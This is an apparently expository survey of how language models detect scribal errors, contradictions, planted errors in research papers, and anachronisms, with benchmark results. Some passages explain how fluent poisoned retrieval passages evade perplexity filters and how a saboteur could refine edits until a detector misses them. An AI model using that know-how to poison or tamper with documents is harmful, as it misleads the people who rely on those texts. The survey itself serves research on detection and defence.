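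The generator occasionally replaces a word with a different one, as a scribe might when copying a text. Its replacements are usually plausible, so the discriminator can't catch them just by flagging improbable words. The discriminator doesn't propose corrections, so an editor who wants one still needs a model that fills in blanks.

### A thousand suspicious words

Random letter changes are easier to catch than most changes scribes made, so Brooks and colleagues assembled a set of real errors. They took the 500 words with the highest ratios from each of two portions of Psellos's works, and Haubold spent over 100 hours checking them against printed editions, manuscripts and parallel passages. He identified 217 errors: 42 from digitisation, 114 from printed editions and 61 from scribes. He judged 546 words to be correct and could not decide on the other 237. For the tests, the team replaced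 the undecided words with 237 randomly chosen words, which they presumed to be correct.

They then trained new models on about 120 million words of Greek that included nothing by Psellos. They also gave GPT-4, a general chatbot model, a few worked examples and asked it to rate how likely each word was to be an error. The best version of each detector had these AUROCs:

| Detector | Digitisation | Print | Scribal |
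|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA discriminator | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| T5, another model that fills blanks | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Even the discriminator did only a little better than chance on scribal errors, and its lead over BERT could easily be luck, since there were only 61 such errors. The labels for scribal errors are also the least certain, because Haubold could check a misprint against the manuscripts but had to argue that a scribe was wrong.

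GPT-4 performed close to chance. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, gave one correct adjective the maximum error score, and its justification swapped the genders of two Greek endings. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current chatbots would do.

How the team selected the words affects all of these results. About three quarters of the words in the test were chosen for their high ratios, which makes the ratio less useful for sorting them than it would be in an ordinary text. More importantly, Haubold never saw errors that the first model scored as normal. The test therefore can't show what share of all the errors in Psellos a detector would find, and that share could be small.

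### Why plausible changes survive

Scribal errors are harder to detect than misprints partly because more people have read them. Later scribes and editors corrected many of the errors that made no sense, so those that remain tend to make sense. A misprint introduced by digitisation may be only a few years old, and perhaps nobody has read the page since.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues point out that if a scribe replaces an unusual expression with an ordinary one, a model will give the altered sentence a higher probability than the original. The replacement word then has low surprisal, and its ratio is low because the original would fit less well.

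A deliberate editor can aim for the same result. Suppose an editor changes the pressure limit in the pump report from 6 to 8 bar wherever it appears. A model might give 8 a probability of 15% and 6 a probability of 20%, for a ratio of 1.3, because the rest of the report fits either figure equally well. If the editor missed one of the three figures, the mismatch might raise the ratio, but only if the model received the figures together. Logion takes at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, about a page, so it would never receive figures from different chapters together.

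An inserted sentence can also go undetected. In "The yearly inspection is enough for this pump", each word is fairly likely given the other words in the sentence, and changing a letter wouldn't make any of them more likely. Logion's creators designed it to find accidental writing errors, and it can't currently propose deleting a word, let alone a sentence.

### Rare words and the harder reading

Many editors care less about AUROC than about how many flags they must check to find a real error. In *Artificial Intelligence and Greek Philology*, edited by Battezzato, Graziosi and Haubold (2025), Yuecheng Li and Haubold checked the first 500 flags in a Logion report on about a fifth of Psellos's works. They judged 278 flags (55.6%) to be wrong. In 91 cases (18.2%), both the flag and the proposed correction were right. They could not settle most of the others.

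Of the top 50 flags, 34 were right and came with a good correction, compared with 2 of the last 50. But 21 of those 34 were digitisation errors or misprints, many of which had produced words that do not exist in Greek. The first flag, with a ratio of 261 million, was a word for sculpture with a letter missing. Li and Haubold compare this part of the report to a more accurate spelling check. Only 23 of the 500 flags led to a convincing correction of a scribe's error, and they were scattered through the list.

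When Logion flags a word wrongly, it tends to replace a rare form with a common one, such as a future tense with a present or a dative with a nominative. For example, Psellos writes that people must eat and drink, and his word for "must drink", *poteon*, occurs nowhere else in his works. Logion proposed *doteon*, "must give". A critic applying the harder-reading rule would keep *poteon*. Ranking words by the ratio works against that rule because it flags rare words that the author wrote and misses easier words that a scribe substituted.

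But the common word is sometimes right. In another passage, ancient poets charm the masses with their "courts", and Logion proposed the more suitable "flutes", which differs by one letter. M. L. West, a textual critic whom Li and Haubold quote, distinguished a more difficult reading from a more unlikely one, and "courts" is merely unlikely. The ratio measures only how likely a word is, so an editor still has to decide whether an unlikely word makes sense.

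Brooks and colleagues report that the discriminator sometimes favours the harder reading. This fits its training, in which the replacements were often more likely than the original words. Its scribal AUROC of 0.59 suggests the advantage is small.

A flag can also help when it is only partly right. In one of Psellos's histories, a man who has been king twice prays for a third and fourth term, and the printed edition continues with a phrase that makes no sense. Logion flagged part of the phrase and suggested three replacements. The third, *hēdy* ("sweet"), had a probability of just 0.05%, but it is the word in the manuscript, where the phrase means that the sun after clouds is sweet. Elsewhere, in a discussion of change, the printed text has a "limb" moving towards whiteness. Logion flagged the small word before "limb". The scholars who followed it up found that the error was in "limb" itself,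 where the manuscripts have "black".

### Newer models for ancient texts

The strongest recent results are for filling gaps. In *Stoicheia*, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026) trained a letter-by-letter model on about 361 million words of Greek. They cut 3,000 gaps of one to ten characters into inscriptions, and the model's first answer was exactly right for 74.5% of them. Two earlier restoration systems from Google DeepMind, Ithaca and Aeneas, scored 63.0% and 64.0%. On six inscriptions that scholars had edited too recently to be in any of the systems' training data, their model scored 64.4% and the best competitor 53.0%.

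Some of Stoicheia's training resembles error detection. The training program hid some letters and replaced others with wrong ones without marking them, and the model had to recover the originals. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland tested it on restoration, grammar and metre, but not on finding errors, so it is unclear how much it would improve on the 2024 detectors. *Apollo Restore* (2026), a large language model for historical Greek, is also built for filling gaps. Better probabilities should help with misprints and clumsy slips, but they may do little for smooth changes, because a better model will assign those a high probability too.

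Often several words fit equally well. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026) tested models on Latin legal documents and had a palaeographer, an expert in old handwriting, review some of the wrong answers for grammar and sense. The paper argues that when the original is lost, any proposal that fits the gap in grammar, content and length is a valid suggestion. That is reasonable for an editor who needs ideas, but it also means that if someone replaces a word with another good candidate, a word-by-word detector will find almost no sign of the change.

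Famous texts are also difficult, because a model that has memorised an altered text will give the alteration a high probability. A current chatbot would probably give a high probability to Milton's "darkness visible", which Bentley rejected, if only because people quote it so often, and it might do so with a well-known forgery for the same reason. To address this, Cullhed and Thörn Cleland released ten versions of Stoicheia, each trained with a different part of Greek literature left out, so that for any passage an editor can pick a version that wasn't trained on it. Memorisation is less of a worry with a private maintenance report.

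Automatic cleaning can smooth a text just as a scribe can. *LAMB* (2026), which presents a language model for Latin, repaired badly scanned texts with a program that takes "editorial liberties" where the text is ambiguous and moves it towards the program's training data. The paper accepts this on the grounds that edited Latin is better than no Latin. A language model also repaired about three quarters of the words in Stoicheia's training collection, under instructions to correct only well-known scanning errors, but Cullhed and Thörn Cleland report no manual check of how well it followed them. If such repairs remove rare forms, detectors trained on the results will be even more likely to flag the rare forms that survive elsewhere.

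### Filters for retrieved passages

Developers of retrieval systems use the same probabilities to reject whole passages. For a passage of *n* words, a filter computes

average surprisal = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁),

and drops the passage if the result exceeds a threshold. Papers usually report perplexity, which is the exponential of this average.

Such filters work against planted text that a program has assembled piece by piece to manipulate a model, because that text is often gibberish. *MIRAGE* (2025) measured the average surprisal of each document for several kinds of planted documents. Those made by one piece-by-piece method had a median close to 5, far above that of clean documents. Fluent planted documents had a median of about 1, and their scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of clean documents. An attacker can get low surprisal just by having a language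 model write the false passage, since such models tend to produce probable words.

Averaging also hides small edits. If someone changes one number in a 200-word passage and that number's surprisal rises from 2 to 8, the passage's average rises by only 0.03. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) proposes scoring a text in chunks and looking for uneven results, on the theory that poisoned texts vary more from one part to the next. In a 20-word chunk, the same edit would raise the average by 0.3. The filter compares each text's unevenness with that of a set of clean texts and flags the outliers. Setting the cut-off at the clean texts' 95th percentile gives a false positive rate of about 5%, which is high if tampering is rare. Scoring in chunks should help when someone pastes a garbled passage into a well-written document, but a fluent false sentence may be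 no more surprising than the sentences around it.

Genuine documents also vary widely in perplexity. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) compared 495 clean passages from a collection of general-knowledge questions with 275 fluent planted ones. The clean passages had a mean perplexity of 29.0 (standard deviation 101.1), while the planted ones clustered around 12.2 (standard deviation 2.1). A perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.548. On a collection of financial texts, the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine ones, so a filter for high perplexity missed all of them. Reversing the filter to reject unusually fluent text would have removed the most reliable genuine passages.

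## Finding contradictions within one document

A surprisal filter would miss the sentence "The yearly inspection is enough for this pump", because it looks wrong only beside the pump report's statement that technicians inspect the pump every three months. To notice the problem, a model has to compare the two sentences, recognise that both concern the routine inspection of the same pump, and judge that they cannot both be true. It can fail at any of these steps. For example, the inspection schedule may refer to the pump only by a part number, or the sentences may be compatible because the insurer does the yearly inspection and the plant does the quarterly ones.

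A document with *n* sentences contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of sentences, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. A 200-sentence report has 19,900 pairs and a 400-sentence report has 79,800. A program that judged every pair separately and wrongly flagged one harmless pair in 1,000 would raise about 20 false alarms on an untouched 200-sentence report. It would also miss any contradiction that takes three or more sentences to see, such as a total that doesn't match its parts.

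Judging whether two sentences conflict is easier when the program can choose the pair. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method for detecting a chatbot's hallucinations in which the program asks the chatbot for a second sentence to compare with one it has already written, and another model judges whether the two conflict. This doesn't work for a document somebody else wrote, because the conflicting sentence is already somewhere in the text and has to be found. Most tests therefore put the whole document in the model's context and have the model search for the contradiction.

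Human readers miss contradictions too. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1992 study by the psychologists José Otero and Walter Kintsch as evidence that people struggle to notice contradictions in unfamiliar, informative texts, especially when the conflicting statements are far apart.

### ContraDoc

ContraDoc, published by Jierui Li, Vipul Raheja and Dhruv Kumar in 2024, is a collection of short documents for testing whether models can find contradictions within a document. Of these documents, 449 contain exactly one sentence that conflicts with something else in the same document, and 442 contain none. The average document has about 38 sentences, which form roughly 700 pairs.

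The contradictions come in eight types. The simplest is negation, where a woman donated her kidney in one sentence and never donated it in another. A numerical contradiction takes an extra step to notice. If all the donors are between 20 and 45, the reader must also realise that 70-year-old Lisa is a donor. Other planted sentences change a detail of an event, an opinion, a mood, a relationship (Jane is Tom's wife, then his sister) or the effect of a cause. The eighth type conflicts with facts about the world, so a model might catch it without comparing sentences.

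Tan and colleagues at American Express used ContraDoc to test GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, two models from 2024. They asked each model to say whether a document contradicted itself and, if so, to quote the sentences involved. GPT-4o answered yes for 76.3% of the contradictory documents, but also for 39.9% of the consistent ones. At those rates, if one document in ten contained a contradiction, fewer than one in five of GPT-4o's yes answers would be correct. Llama answered yes for 61.6% of the contradictory documents and 25.4% of the consistent ones.

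The researchers cared more about localisation, and they scored the quoted sentences in three ways. If *E* is the set of sentences labelled as inconsistent and *Ê* is the set the model quotes, then for each document:

- evidence hit = 1 if *Ê* contains all of *E*, and 0 otherwise
- evidence precision = |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*Ê*|
- evidence recall = |*E* ∩ *Ê*| / |*E*|

Each score is an average over all the contradictory documents, and a document that the model wrongly calls consistent scores zero. Li and colleagues had used only the hit rate, which a model could push to 100% by quoting the entire document, whereas precision penalises that. On ContraDoc, though, a model that quotes exactly the right pair of sentences gets a precision of only 50%, because the prompt asks for the sentences that contradict each other, normally two, but the answer key lists only the planted one.

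### Redact and retry

Models tend to stop after finding one problem. Tan and colleagues showed this by joining pairs of contradictory documents to make 224 longer ones, each with two planted sentences. They questioned GPT-4o several times about each document, took the majority verdict and pooled its quotes. GPT-4o recognised 87.8% of the documents as contradictory and found 39% of the planted sentences, but it found both in only 4.6% of documents.

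Their remedy, redact-and-retry, works like this:

1. The model receives the document, states whether it contradicts itself, and quotes the sentences involved.
2. If the answer is yes, a program deletes the quoted sentences and leaves the rest in order.
3. The model receives the shortened document with the same question. The program repeats the deletion and the question until the model answers no.
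4. The program pools the quotes from every round. The model's first answer stands as the verdict on the document.
5. In a final filtering step, the model receives only the pooled sentences, without the document, and must return the ones that are truly inconsistent. It has to return at least one.

Tan and colleagues expected the deletions to help by leaving the model less text to search. But removing two sentences from a 38-sentence document eliminates only about a tenth of the sentence pairs, so the main benefit may be that the model can't repeat its previous answer. Deletion can also make the contradiction impossible to find in later rounds. If the model wrongly quotes the genuine sentence about quarterly inspections alongside an irrelevant one, the program deletes the only evidence against the planted sentence.

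These are the average scores on ContraDoc:

| Method | GPT-4o hit rate | GPT-4o precision | Llama hit rate | Llama precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 53.6% | 26.7% | 41.2% | 19.7% |
| Several requests, majority verdict | 55.6% | 22.3% | 43.8% | 15.7% |
| Model reviews its own answer | 49.0% | 24.3% | 19.6% | 9.3% |
| Redact-and-retry, no filter | 63.4% | 20.3% | 47.5% | 15.5% |
| Redact-and-retry, with filter | 57.1% | 28.9% | 40.8% | 20.1% |

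The filtered version's improvement is modest on these figures, though Tan and colleagues call it substantial and recommend that version. Compared with a single request, it found the planted sentence in about 16 more of the 449 documents with GPT-4o, and in about two fewer with Llama. The unfiltered version found it in about 44 more with GPT-4o, but it quoted more than six sentences per flagged document instead of about two. A person checking a short report could easily read six sentences, so the unfiltered version may be more useful.

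Neither version changes the verdict on the document, so GPT-4o still flagged 39.9% of the consistent documents. Asking GPT-4o to review its own answer cut that to 14.4% but lowered recall from 76.3% to 67.0%, which is worthwhile if contradictions are rare. The same request lowered Llama's recall much more, from 61.6% to 26.7%.

### Errors planted in research papers

Research papers are much longer than ContraDoc's documents, and their claims, methods and results have to agree. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers accepted by ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each listed the main claims of 623 papers and wrote an error to undermine each claim. They could edit several passages for a single error so that the paper stayed coherent.

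The researchers then removed the easy errors. A fresh copy of the model that had written an error judged whether it was too obvious. If it wasn't, the researchers gave another copy the altered paper, told it that somebody had broken a claim, and asked it to find the passage. They kept only the errors this copy missed, which were 632 of GPT 5's 9,154 and 1,560 of Gemini's 4,025. They then discarded papers that no longer compiled and kept one error per paper from each model, which left 713 errors.

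Five models received the altered papers as PDFs and could each return up to ten suspicious excerpts, ranked by importance. An answer counted as correct if any excerpt sufficiently matched a passage affected by the error. The best model, GPT 5, had the error among its excerpts in 39.1% of cases, among its top three in 19.2%, and in first place in 9.0%. Counting all excerpts, DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 reached 35.2%, and Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 19.8% and 23.4%. Part of the gap arose because GPT 5 and DeepSeek typically returned nine excerpts and Gemini only four.

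The scores are low partly because of the filtering, so they don't estimate what share of ordinary errors these models would find. Many of the errors are also conceptual flaws rather than contradictions between two sentences. But FLAWS is a good model of careful sabotage, because a saboteur could also write many versions of an edit, run a detector on each, and keep one that it missed. A saboteur needs only one such edit, so this could work even though only 7% of GPT 5's errors survived the filtering.

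### Scores of 2026 models

Newer models do better on similar tests, but the papers and errors differ, so the scores don't directly measure progress on FLAWS. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. On the 24 papers they gave to the strongest models, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors in a single request and Claude Opus 4.7 caught 54.3%. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the systems between March and June 2026. GPT-5.5 caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42.

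In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors, classified by type and severity, into copies of 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers, with up to four errors per copy. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 caught 61.3% of the errors in astrophysics and 81.1% in machine learning. It did well on numerical errors, such as an abstract that no longer matches the results or percentages that add up to more than 100, catching 79.5% in astrophysics and 91.1% in machine learning. It did nearly as well on a mixed group ranging from typos to an abstract that contradicts the body of the paper (72.7% and 84.4%). It was weakest on misquoted citations in astrophysics, catching 18.2%, since checking those often requires the cited paper.

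Language models detect contradictions of a document's main claims more easily than contradictions of its details. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had a model map how the statements in each of 257 papers support one another, then planted 1,164 contradictions at varying numbers of steps from a main claim. Their reviewing system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4 and goes over the paper three times before writing a review, caught more than 70% of contradictions of the main claims when they pooled four reviews. Detection rates fell with distance from the main claims, both for their system and for the older ones they compared it with. In a report that is mainly about replacing a seal, the pump's inspection interval would probably be a detail far from the main claims.

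Every system missed seven of Litvak's errors, all of them deletions. In one paper he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, along with the details of their pre-registration (a public plan filed before the data come in). A careful reviewer would ask for both, but the remaining text doesn't contradict itself.

**Reading in pieces.** OpenAIReview, an open-source program that Nguyen and colleagues tested, reads a paper one passage at a time. The model checks each passage against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far, and a separate request then updates the summary. The number of checks grows in proportion to the paper's length instead of its square. With GPT-5.5, this raised detection from 59.8% to 71.6%. Detection of false claims rose from 67.0% to 83.3%, but detection of small changes inside equations, which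 a reader can usually catch without looking elsewhere in the paper, rose only from 45.8% to 47.3%. The model can't compare a passage with a detail the summary left out unless that detail is in a neighbouring passage.

Different models miss different errors, so combining their findings catches more. Litvak's systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best one alone caught 71. The six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3%. Combining findings also adds false alarms, and neither study measured how many there were.

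*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a flaw when they don't have to search for it. The researchers showed models two versions of a proposed experiment, about 1,050 words long, that typically differed in only 2% of the text. One was faithful to a published paper and the other contained a planted flaw. The model had to choose the sounder version in both orders of presentation, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but declined to answer some. The researchers had already removed pairs that a group of models found easy, so scores would be higher on an unfiltered set. When models chose wrongly, they often preferred the flawed version because it was more specific or closer to common practice. A saboteur could exploit this by making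 a false passage more detailed than the true one.

### Asking for a review and asking for errors

People who give a model a document usually want a summary, an answer or perhaps a general review, and rarely ask it to look for contradictions. Xi and colleagues point to a 2023 experiment in which Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah planted one error in each of 13 short papers. Models such as GPT-4 were poor at finding the errors when asked to review the papers and better when asked specifically to look for errors.

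Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 planted errors, mostly contradictions. He made sure that the evidence against each error stayed in the paper, so the models could detect all of them. They caught 12.1% of the errors when they wrote an ordinary review, and 22.2% when they were also told to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the claims about figures against the images.

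Both of Alharbi's models are well behind the current leaders, but their detection rates varied by type of error. In ordinary reviews of the text alone, Pixtral caught 67% of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, which a reader can spot within one sentence. It caught 36% of the numbers that conflicted with a value elsewhere in the document, and Qwen caught 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as accuracy described as falling when the tables show it rising.

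Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of checking instructions. The table shows the share of planted errors each model found with the short and the long prompt:

| Model | Astrophysics, short | Astrophysics, long | Machine learning, short | Machine learning, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
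| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

The instructions helped the weaker models most. GPT-5.5 apparently looked for errors in the astrophysics papers without much prompting. The long prompt also explained how to check mathematics, numbers and citations, so the gains don't come only from asking for errors. The prompt's length probably doesn't explain the gains, since GPT-5.5 scored 68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning with a shorter version.

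The prompt mattered even more for Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. It had the same model and tools under both prompts. Zubeldia and colleagues examined its astrophysics runs and found that with the short prompt, it only read each paper and replied. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the papers' figures, and detection rose from 28.8% to 61.0%.

More searching could also produce more false alarms, so Zubeldia and colleagues examined what the systems flagged in unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly wrong. The long prompt had mixed effects. On the machine-learning papers, it reduced GPT-5.5's wrong flags from 12 to 9, but it also reduced all flags from 131 to 69, so the share that were wrong rose from 9% to 13%. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, and 67% of those that the stronger systems raised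 in the machine-learning papers were wrong.

These percentages are shares of flags, so they give little indication of how often a model would raise at least one false alarm on a clean document. Asking a model to look for errors is also different from warning it that somebody may have altered the text.

### Planted errors and genuine ones

If a model writes the planted error, the wording may reveal the edit. When Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their contradictions, the raters found that 34% didn't follow smoothly from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A model could flag such a passage because it is awkward, without noticing what it contradicts. Most of these tests guard against this by checking the model's explanation as well as the location. FLAWS is more vulnerable because it requires only a matching excerpt, but the researchers who checked 118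 of its errors by hand found no surface inconsistencies.

An error can also be too easy to find because of its content. Models found nearly everything in Litvak's first set, so he made the errors subtler and began deleting text. Nguyen and colleagues raise a problem that is harder to fix. The errors one model thinks to insert may be the kind that other models readily notice. The filtering in FLAWS instead favors errors that models miss.

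A test whose edits leave awkward joins can still be useful for studying tampering, because real interpolations have them too. Critics suspect the paragraph on Jesus in Josephus partly because the next story follows badly from it. Such a test measures how well a model catches clumsy tampering, and its scores mislead only when someone uses them to predict how well the model would catch skilled tampering.

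Teo and colleagues also tested their system on genuine errors, using papers withdrawn by their authors because of a mistake. In 26.1% of cases, the system raised a problem similar to the one given in the withdrawal note, far below its score on planted contradictions of main claims. But most of those papers were in mathematics and physics, while the system was built for machine learning, and some withdrawal notes are too vague to match with confidence.

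Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, reported much higher scores on 29 genuine errors in equations and proofs. The errors came from SPOT, a collection of published papers with mistakes that their authors had acknowledged. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in one request. Google's tool, which divides the paper into sections and uses more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7%. These rates are imprecise because there were only 29 errors, and finding a gap in a proof is a different skill from connecting two sentences. Still, the results suggest that genuine errors are not always harder for models to find than planted ones.

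Published papers also contain many genuine errors, which interfere with the tests. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most were minor, such as a wrong formula that didn't affect the main result.

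A model taking the FLAWS test might therefore fill several of its ten places with genuine mistakes and get no credit for them. This should affect the top-one and top-three scores most, because a single genuine error can push the planted one off such a short list. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to limit this problem, but the papers Bianchi and colleagues checked had also passed peer review.

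These tests measure precision less reliably than recall. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, notes that SPOT counts every finding outside its answer key as a false positive, even though at least one of them was a true error. Litvak avoided this problem by not measuring false positives. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on his ten papers to catch 71 planted errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

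A correctly flagged error can still be a false alarm for someone looking for tampering, because it may be an honest mistake. If the checker's precision holds for other papers, it finds about four such mistakes in a typical one. It also caught 60% of the 90 errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted. If somebody altered one sentence of such a paper, the checker would miss the change about 40% of the time. Otherwise, it would list the change among several honest mistakes.

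## Spotting anachronisms and false facts

A program that only compares a document's sentences with one another will accept any set of mutually consistent falsehoods. To catch the pump report's mention of a safety rule from 2023, a reader has to know the dates of the report and the rule from outside the sentence.

To spot an anachronism, a reader dates the document and then works out when each word, office, object or event in it first became possible. A passage is anachronistic if it contains something that first became possible after the document's date.

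The first step can fail when a document has no date. Historians often date an undated text by the latest thing it mentions. If the pump report were undated, that method would give 2023, and the added sentence would look normal because it had helped to set the date. 2023 would look wrong only if the report stated its date or contained a good deal of other evidence for 2019.

The second step depends on whether the reader is dating a fact or the language. A factual anachronism can be ruled out before a definite date. A radio handbook of 1924 can't discuss the ferrite rod antenna, which did not exist until the 1940s, and a Roman emperor could not list satraps among his great men, as Valla pointed out. Wording can seldom be ruled out this way. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares two sentences about why blood flows, one from a medical textbook of 1888 that names the "real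 cause" and one from a present-day language model that names the "primary driver". The words "primary" and "driver" both existed in 1888, but the phrase is rare before 1960, so it is unlikely in a text from 1888 but not impossible. To notice this, a reader needs a sense of how often people used a phrase in each period.

### Objects and lifetimes

The simplest tests of factual anachronism use a single sentence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a test in which a model must say whether the parts of a sentence belong to the same time. In one example, a man speaks into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima.

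*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) reports two larger tests on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. In the first, each statement paired a US president with an activity, such as flying in an airplane while in office, and GPT-4.1 labelled it possible or not possible. A statement counted as possible if the president's term ended in or after the year the activity became available. The researchers left out presidents who served between a technology's invention and its first recorded use in the White House, since the right answer for them is debatable. They grouped the statements in batches of 6, 10 or 20, and ran 100 trials each with all statements possible, all impossible, or half and half.

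In the batches of 6 and 20, GPT-4.1 labelled 98.2% to 99.8% of statements correctly. Its few mistakes were mostly on statements close to the boundary between possible and impossible. For example, it denied that Zachary Taylor could have been photographed as president, but accepted that John Quincy Adams could have been, although Adams left office ten years before photography became practical. The paper also marks GPT-4.1 wrong for denying that Ulysses S. Grant used the White House telephone, but that answer may be right, because the paper dates the telephone to 1879, two years after Grant left office.

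In the second test, GPT-4.1 had to say whether two, three or four presidents were all alive at the same time. They were if

latest birth in the group ≤ earliest death in the group.

These are the shares it got right in batches of six questions, where the answers were either all yes or all no:

| Presidents in the group | Lifetimes overlapped | Lifetimes did not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.6% | 94.4% |
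| 3 | 79.7% | 92.9% |
| 4 | 62.4% | 95.5% |

GPT-4.1 stayed good at recognising impossible groups, but it called more than a third of the genuine four-way overlaps impossible, which would be false alarms in a search for tampering. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman had checked that the model knew when each president took office, but this test depends on dates of birth and death, so gaps in knowledge may explain some of the errors.

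GPT-4.1 also confused unlikely events with impossible ones. When asked about letters between historical figures, it first answered that Rutherford B. Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower could not have met, then stated that their lives overlapped from 1890 to 1893, when Hayes died and Eisenhower was two. An anachronism detector has to distinguish the unlikely from the impossible, because an unlikely meeting may have happened and may be the most interesting fact in a document.

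Current models would probably do much better on the anachronism tests. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran those tests only on GPT-4.1, but they also had several models put lists of presidents in order, which, like comparing several lifetimes, requires keeping track of dates. GPT-4.1 never got a list of 30 or more exactly right, while GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking made no errors on lists of up to 43.

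Knowing the relevant date matters as much as reasoning about it. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests models on historical consistency in images. On 84 difficult pairs of images, GPT-4o scored 10.7%. When the researchers added a hint naming the object in question and the period when it was invented or came into wide use, GPT-4o's score rose to 92.9%. Gemini-Pro's score rose from 72.6% to 91.7%, but Llama-11B's stayed at 4.8%. The hint both supplied the date and told the model which object to look at, so the results can't show whether GPT-4o had lacked the date or had failed to pick out the object.

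That second difficulty is likely to be greater in a long document. In the tests on presidents, the researchers chose the two, three or four things whose dates the model had to compare. A 200-sentence report mentions hundreds of things with a date of origin, and a reader has no obvious reason to check most of them.

### The language of a period

A model can be much better at writing convincing period prose than at detecting details that don't belong in it, or the reverse.

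In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A smaller model that they had trained to date prose placed most of the continuations around the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one made no useful difference. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period, and the dating model assigned its continuations dates almost indistinguishable from those of genuine text.

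Human experts were harder to fool. For a second test, the researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on questions paired with period answers. Experts then read four answers to the same question, three by models and one from a period book. They picked the genuine answer 56% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the trained model's answer 30% of the time. But experts who judged answers one at a time, without a genuine one for comparison, found the task very difficult and often had to look things up. They agreed on whether an answer was plausible for 1914 in 79.4% of cases, but some agreement would be expected by chance because they called most answers plausible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.554, indicating moderate agreement.

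*Chronologic* extended this work to newer models. It asks them to write as a particular kind of author from between 1831 and 1930, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. On the hardest writing tasks, the best model, GPT-5.6, scored 71.7 on a scale where genuine answers average 90. The researchers then showed each model its own low-scoring answers, each beside the genuine one. The reasoning models rejected their own answer 71% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

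Informal trials support the same conclusion. Underwood and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and told it that two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. It correctly identified the other two, one written by a language model and one from an earlier period. It suspected the language model's sentence because no fabric or type of sleeve was named, details a fashion writer of the time could hardly have avoided. However, Claude had been told how many sentences didn't belong, which someone checking an old document wouldn't know.

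*Chronologic* also includes two classifiers that could serve as detectors. The first estimates when a passage was written, and was trained on 66,000 passages dated from 1700 to the 2020s. For unseen passages from 1831 to 1930, its error is 16.7 years, on a measure that also penalises vague predictions. That is accurate enough to raise doubts about a 1920s sentence in an 1840s book, but not to tell 2023 from 2019. An estimate of 1907 may be normal for genuine prose from 1880, so *Chronologic* compares each estimate with those for genuine passages of similar date and length.

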